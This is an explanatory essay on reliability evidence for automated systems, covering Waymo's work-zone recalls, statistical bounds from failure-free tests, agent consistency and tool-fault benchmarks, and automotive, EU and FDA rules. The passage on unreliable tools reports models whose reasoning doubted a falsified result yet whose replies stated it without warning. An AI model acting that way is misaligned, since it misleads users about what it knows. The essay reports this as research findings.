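Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) describes 13 cases in which its cars entered freeway work zones. Six were in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April, when cars drove past ramp closure signs without recognising them. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received and responded to information about closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane. Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on 8 June to recall 3,871 cars.

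The Phoenix cars failed to recognise the closure. According to the report, the Bay Area cars' software may have missed the work zone, given too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway, or both. More training examples might help with missed work zones, but a car that recognises the cones and still drives between them needs software that ranks hazards differently.

Waymo's update addressed both causes. It also made cars slow down when they detected a possible work zone. This form of reduced function is useful because the software doesn't have to confirm the work zone first. At a lower speed, the car has more time to stop for a worker, and remote staff have more time to help. Waymo began to return cars to freeways on 25 June, and by 29 June every driverless car had the new software.

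Five of the entries happened on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area, which fits a shared cause. Cars with the same software will tend to repeat a mistake until someone closes the gap or changes their routes, whereas a human driver who misses a closure sign usually doesn't make the next driver more likely to miss it. A fleet operator can prevent repeats by warning every car after the first entry, if it notices that entry in time.

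### California's ban and the November recalls

The June update did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame.

The next day, a Waymo car tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan describes this manoeuvre, called a traffic break, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*. Police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all the lanes, often so that crews ahead can clear debris or an accident. No cones or painted lines mark the closure, so a driver has to infer from the officers' behaviour that overtaking is forbidden. According to Rivers, the Waymo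 briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way.

On 11 November, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. A DMV spokesperson told the Associated Press that the cars posed an "imminent hazard" because they repeatedly entered work zones where people and equipment were present (*California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, 2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway trips in its other markets. On 19 November it filed two recalls, which appear to cover its entire fleet of 4,488 cars, according to Rivers.

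In one recall, Waymo describes the defect as cars entering closed freeway lanes and continuing to drive in them. This description doesn't establish whether the cars failed to detect the closure or detected it and responded incorrectly. The traffic break is just as hard to classify, because a video shows the car's movements but not what its software detected. The June update had improved the response to emergency vehicles when a car detected that it might be in a work zone, so the improvement may not have applied when police held back traffic on an otherwise open freeway.

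The other recall concerns junctions where a person directs traffic. Claims Journal reports that a Waymo followed an officer's directions, then was in a collision after the officer was temporarily hidden from view. A human driver would normally remember that the officer was still there. Waymo completed its software update for this fault on 6 November, before it filed the recall.

As of late November, Waymo was still working on a fix for the closed lanes, so its fallback was to keep its driverless cars off freeways. This limit is easier to enforce than the one for floods because freeways are already on the map. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that Waymo continued driverless rides on city streets and freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably detect and respond to work zones,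 emergency vehicles and other hazards before it lifts the ban.

### A good average and repeated failures

Waymo says its cars have 82% fewer injury crashes and 95% fewer serious crashes than comparable human drivers. The 82% figure comes from its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. The company also says nobody was hurt and no car crashed in the closed-lane incidents, and Potter quotes it calling them "largely isolated incidents".

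A car can be much safer than people on average and much more dangerous in rare conditions. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million miles everywhere. A robotaxi has 0.17 per million miles in ordinary conditions, but 10 per million in unusual ones, which make up 1 mile in 1,000. Its average is

0.999 × 0.17 + 0.001 × 10 ≈ 0.18

With these invented rates, the robotaxi's overall injury crash rate is 82% below the human rate, even though the robotaxi is ten times as dangerous as a person in the unusual conditions. Over 270 million miles, it would have about 49 injury crashes, only about three of them in those conditions. Waymo's real rate in work zones could be higher or lower than the one assumed here.

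The average also depends on where the cars drive. If unusual conditions rose to 1 mile in 100, the robotaxi's rate would be about 0.27, and its advantage over human drivers would shrink from 82% to 73%, even with no change to the software. Waymo opened freeways to riders only in 2025, so most of the miles in its analysis probably come from city streets. The analysis ends before the incidents of October and November.

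Even a complete crash record would omit much of what went wrong. If a car drives past workers without hitting anyone, or makes an ambulance wait, its miles count as safe in the average. Crash figures are still the best available measure of harm on ordinary trips, and 82% is a large difference.

Waymo's description of the incidents as "isolated" is less convincing. They were rare compared with the number of trips, but seven cars made the same mistake on one day, and similar mistakes recurred after a fleet-wide update. California's order fits both facts, because it takes the cars off the roads where the failures recurred and lets them keep driving on city streets.

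## Showing that a system is reliable enough

A fleet's crash record builds up only after the cars are on the road. Before release, a developer has to judge from tests whether a system is reliable enough, and rarer failures take more tests to rule out.

### What failure-free tests prove

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial, independently of the other trials. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

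(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure in those trials would raise the bound to about 0.16%.

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars do no worse, a developer would need

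3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so the same test for injuries takes only about 4 million miles.

These figures are minimums because they assume a perfect record. Kalra and Paddock calculate that estimating a death rate to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles of driving, during which about 96 deaths would occur. Lowering the confidence level to 50%, which they say carmakers sometimes use for components, would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles without a death.

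### When the 3/n rule applies

Waymo's 270 million driverless miles are close to the 275 million in the calculation, but the company kept changing its software over those miles. Strictly, the count restarts at zero with each new version. A developer can argue that a small update leaves most of the old evidence valid, but that is a judgement, and a single release caused Waymo's cars to drive past stopped school buses.

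The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose a car completes 3,000 test drives without a failure, but only 60 of them are at night. The upper bound on the failure rate at night is then about 5%. If 40% of trips in use are at night, the overall failure rate could still be 2%, which is well above the 0.1% bound that 3,000 representative drives would give.

Repeated questions cause a similar problem when testing a language model. A test that asks 300 questions ten times each produces 3,000 answers, but for estimating the failure rate on new questions it is little better than 300 trials, which give a bound of 1%. The bound also assumes that every failure is noticed. If the checker catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n.

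*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post on a mailing list for safety engineers, defends the calculation even though its assumptions rarely hold. If the evidence would be too weak to support a reliability claim even for an unchanging system in unchanging conditions, the claim is certainly too optimistic. The post also argues that developers should combine the mileage with what they knew beforehand, since nobody would build a vehicle without taking many precautions first.

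An invented example shows how much this can help. Engineers believe there is a 90% chance that their car has a tenth of the death rate of human drivers, and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw gives it twice the human rate. The chance of driving 100 million miles without a death is about 11% with the flaw and about 90% without it. After such a death-free run, the probability of the flaw falls from 10% to 1.4%. If the engineers had initially put that probability at 50%, it would still be 11% after the run, so the result depends heavily on how good the earlier evidence was.

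### Error budgets

Most operators of online services accept some failures. Google's *Embracing Risk* describes how the company's teams set a reliability target for each service, called a service level objective, and treat the failures it permits as an error budget. If a service has to answer 99.999% of queries in a quarter, its error budget is 0.001% of them. An incident in which 0.0002% of the quarter's queries fail uses a fifth of the budget. Developers can release new versions while some of the budget remains. Once it runs out, they pause releases and work on reliability.

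The error budget settles arguments between developers, who want to release quickly, and the engineers who keep the service running. It also discourages teams from making a service more reliable than it needs to be. In one of Google's examples, a service earns $1 million, so raising its availability from 99.9% to 99.99% is worth only $900.

An error budget works well for crashes and delays because the servers can record them, but it doesn't count wrong answers that arrive on time. A service with 2.5 million requests a day and a 99.99% target is allowed 250 failures a day. If 1% of its answers were wrong, it would give about 25,000 wrong answers a day without any of them counting against the budget.

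A team could set a separate limit on wrong answers and grade a sample. By the 3/n rule, showing that fewer than 1 answer in 10,000 is wrong takes about 30,000 graded answers with no mistakes. The grader would also have to be more accurate than that, or its own errors would outnumber the model's. Checking a limit of 1% takes only about 300 error-free answers, but that limit may be far too loose for medical advice.

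Counting errors also treats them all alike. Google compares a contacts app that sometimes fails to show a profile picture with one that shows a user's private contacts to somebody else. The two faults might affect the same number of requests, but the second could justify taking the whole service down. A language model's error budget would have to distinguish clumsy wording from a wrong dosage.

### Average success and consistency

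An agent that succeeds on 90% of independent attempts succeeds five times running only

0.9⁵ ≈ 59%

of the time. Another agent might always succeed on nine tasks in ten and always fail on the tenth. It has the same average, but it succeeds five times running on 90% of tasks, and its owner can learn which tasks to keep away from it.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure this difference with a score for outcome consistency. If p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeds at a task, the score for that task is

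(2p − 1)²

and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. The first agent above would score 0.64 and the second 1. With few runs the score is biased upwards. Over five runs, a task with a true success rate of 50% scores 0.2 on average.

The team ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks were 26 airline customer-service cases from the τ-bench benchmark and 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing and work with files. Accuracy rose a lot over the two years, but the overall reliability score rose only slightly. That score combines consistency, robustness and how well a model's confidence predicts its success.

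The team publishes its results on a leaderboard. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives OpenAI's GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 79.5% and an outcome consistency of 0.83. On GAIA, Princeton HAL reports lower accuracy (62.8%) and much lower consistency (0.60) for the same model. Consistency is no use without accuracy, though. Princeton HAL reports that Claude 3 Haiku, a 2024 Anthropic model, had a consistency of 0.76 on τ-bench but an accuracy of 20.5%, so it mostly failed the same tasks every time.

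Small benchmarks limit what we can conclude from any of these scores. Even if an agent passed all 26 airline tasks in all five runs, it could still fail on about 11% of similar tasks, because the five runs repeat the same 26 tasks.

Rewording the instructions also changed the results. The team reworded each task in five ways that kept its meaning, and some versions included typing errors and abbreviations. On GAIA, the models kept between 66% and 100% of their accuracy.

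### Agents with failing tools

Rabanser and colleagues also made tools fail. On GAIA, 14 of the 15 models kept at least 95% of their accuracy, but the test was mild. The software injected a fault into 20% of calls and then automatically retried up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery on successive retries. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so an error reached the agent in only about 2% of calls.

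*Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, October 2026) reports a harsher test. MCP, the Model Context Protocol, is a common way to connect language models to tools. The team used a program that could return errors, delay or drop responses, or alter their contents as they passed between the agent and its tools. They based the mix of faults on 57,240 discussions of bugs and code changes in 1,774 open-source projects. About 91% of the faults were permanent, so retrying the same call would not help.

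The experiment had 1,350 runs, covering 25 tasks, two of OpenAI's open models and three kinds of agent software, with and without faults. Faults lowered the average task-completion score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10. The agents still finished more than 90% of their runs, so an operator who counted only finished runs would have missed most of the damage.

The larger model, with 120 billion weights, did no better than the one with 20 billion. It completed 91.1% of its runs with faults, compared with 95.6% for the smaller model, a gap that could be due to chance. Two models from one family provide little evidence about the effect of size in general. Part of the drop in score was unavoidable, because an agent can't complete a task that depends on a permanently broken tool and can at best report the problem. The mix of faults also probably contains a larger share of permanent ones than agents meet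 in ordinary use, because developers are more likely to report bugs that persist.

A tool that returns a believable wrong answer is harder to deal with than one that returns an error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of three tools and counted how often 14 models repeated the false content in their final answers. For example, an altered search result might list the former chancellor Olaf Scholz as Germany's current leader.

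| Tool | Repeated the false content | Did so when right without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Second model that summarises documents | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Program that runs code | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The last column matters most, because an agent is supposed to rely on a tool for things it doesn't know. In those cases, the model had given the correct answer in at least two of three attempts without the tool. Even when the altered search results gave an unrelated answer, such as "11" for the name of the chancellor, the models repeated it 12.6% of the time.

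When agents had to look up a fact and then calculate with it, false results from both tools reduced average accuracy from over 98% to between 20% and 26%. In some runs, the model's written reasoning included doubts about the result and even the right answer, but its reply gave the false one, usually without a warning. Instructions to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools and lowered accuracy only slightly when the tools were right.

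*AgentNoiseBench* (2026) finds that every family of models was more sensitive to disturbances in the tools than to disturbances in the user's messages. It suggests that this may be partly because the simulated users were hard to control.

An agent can therefore do well on one of these measures and badly on another. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting the measures separately and setting a minimum for each before testing starts. This prevents a high average from hiding a dangerous weakness and stops a developer from choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. The minimums depend on how much harm a failure would do.

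### Numerical targets for car electronics

Carmakers can follow standards that specify some of these minimums. ISO 26262, which covers malfunctioning electronics, assigns each hazard an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Texas Instruments (2020) lists the targets for random hardware faults at the upper three levels:

| Level | Single-point fault metric | Latent-fault metric | Dangerous failures per billion hours |
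|---|---|---|---|
| ASIL B | at least 90% | at least 60% | at most 100 |
| ASIL C | at least 97% | at least 80% | at most 100 |
| ASIL D | at least 99% | at least 90% | at most 10 |

The single-point fault metric is the share of possible faults, weighted by likelihood, that the system can tolerate when they occur alone. *Measuring ISO 26262 Metrics of Analog Circuitry in ICs* describes software that measures this share by injecting one defect at a time into a simulated circuit and checking whether a safety function fails. The latent-fault metric covers faults that are dangerous only in combination. The chip maker Renesas gives the example of a broken clock monitor, which does no harm until the clock it monitors also fails.

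The failure rates in the last column are too low to prove by testing. By the 3/n rule, showing fewer than 10 failures per billion hours would take 300 million hours without a failure, or about 34,000 years for a single unit. Engineers calculate the rate instead. If a chip's components have 1,000 potentially dangerous faults per billion hours and its safety mechanisms catch 99% of them, 10 per billion hours remain. According to Infineon, the standard also allows another way to assess this risk.

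The calculation depends on accurate failure rates and detection rates. Google's known defective accelerators produced a median of 916,000 wrong outputs per billion hours. If one chip in 1,000 had that error rate, the average for all chips would be about 900 per billion hours, or 90 times the ASIL D limit. Those were data-centre chips, and many wrong outputs would not endanger anyone, but a calculation that left out such defects could greatly underestimate the risk.

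The targets also leave out systematic failures. These are not mathematically predictable, as Microchip's *Abbreviations and Definitions* explains, so engineers have to prevent them through careful design and analysis. A computer could meet every target in the table and still run a model that doesn't recognise a ramp closure sign.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448 covers that kind of hazard. Developers look for conditions that could cause harm, such as glare or an unusual roadworks layout, then improve the system or restrict its operating domain. They also have to consider dangerous situations that nobody has thought of yet.

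Tests can put an upper limit on how often new kinds of hazard arise, but not a very reassuring one. If 3,000 hours of varied driving reveal no new kind, new kinds probably appear less than once in 1,000 hours. A fleet of 1,000 cars could still encounter one every hour. ISO 21448 sets no universal failure rate like those in ISO 26262. The developer has to choose and justify a criterion for acceptable risk, then argue that the tests were varied enough.

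ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), is a newer document that covers AI in road vehicles, as well as AI outside the vehicle that can affect safety. It is a publicly available specification, which is quicker to produce and more provisional than a full standard. It addresses systematic errors, random hardware errors and "output insufficiencies", where a model's output is not good enough for safe driving. It therefore covers together the kinds of failure that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 treat separately.

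The specification describes properties that a developer can use to argue that an AI system poses no unreasonable risk. A draft from August 2024 has sections on data, system architecture, and the choice of metrics and thresholds. But ISO says the document does not give details of particular methods such as deep neural networks. A developer still has to decide how many missed pedestrians are too many and which test images are representative. ISO marked the specification for revision on 10 February 2026, so it may soon change.

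### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes reliability a legal duty for high-risk systems, such as those that assess job applicants or people's creditworthiness. Under Article 15, providers must design these systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must also state in the instructions for use how accurate each system is and how they measured this.

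The systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, inside the system and in its surroundings. The article mentions backups and fail-safe plans as ways to do this. If a system keeps learning after release, the provider must reduce the risk that the system's biased outputs become its training data, a feedback loop like the one in the intensive-care example.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for accuracy or robustness. The appropriate level depends on the system's purpose and on what is technically possible, and European standards are meant to supply more detail. A stated accuracy can mislead a buyer whose customers differ from the people in the provider's tests.

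These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reports the new dates in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cars come under separate EU approval rules, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

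### Planned changes to medical AI

A model can become outdated if it never changes, but changing it weakens the evidence from earlier tests. American law offers medical device manufacturers a way to deal with both problems. Normally, they need new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, manufacturers have been able to ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make the changes in it without a new application each time.

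The FDA's guidance on these plans for AI, which it finalised in December 2024, recommends three parts:

1. A description of the planned changes, such as retraining on images from a new type of scanner.
2. A protocol for making and testing them, covering the data, the retraining, the pass marks and the way updates reach users.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, including how several changes might interact.

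Suppose a model detects pneumonia in 90% of the X-rays that show it. Its plan might allow the manufacturer to retrain it every year, as long as the new version's sensitivity is at most two percentage points lower. Measuring a sensitivity of 90% to within two points takes about 860 patients with pneumonia. If 1% of patients have it, a random sample would need about 86,000 X-rays. The manufacturer could reduce that number by collecting extra pneumonia cases, but would then have to show that they resemble the cases hospitals see.

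The FDA reviews the pass marks in advance, which prevents the manufacturer from relaxing them after a disappointing test. The agency still has to judge how large a loss is acceptable and whether the test patients are typical. The plan covers only changes the manufacturer makes to the device. If a hospital's patients change while the model stays the same, someone has to detect that by monitoring.
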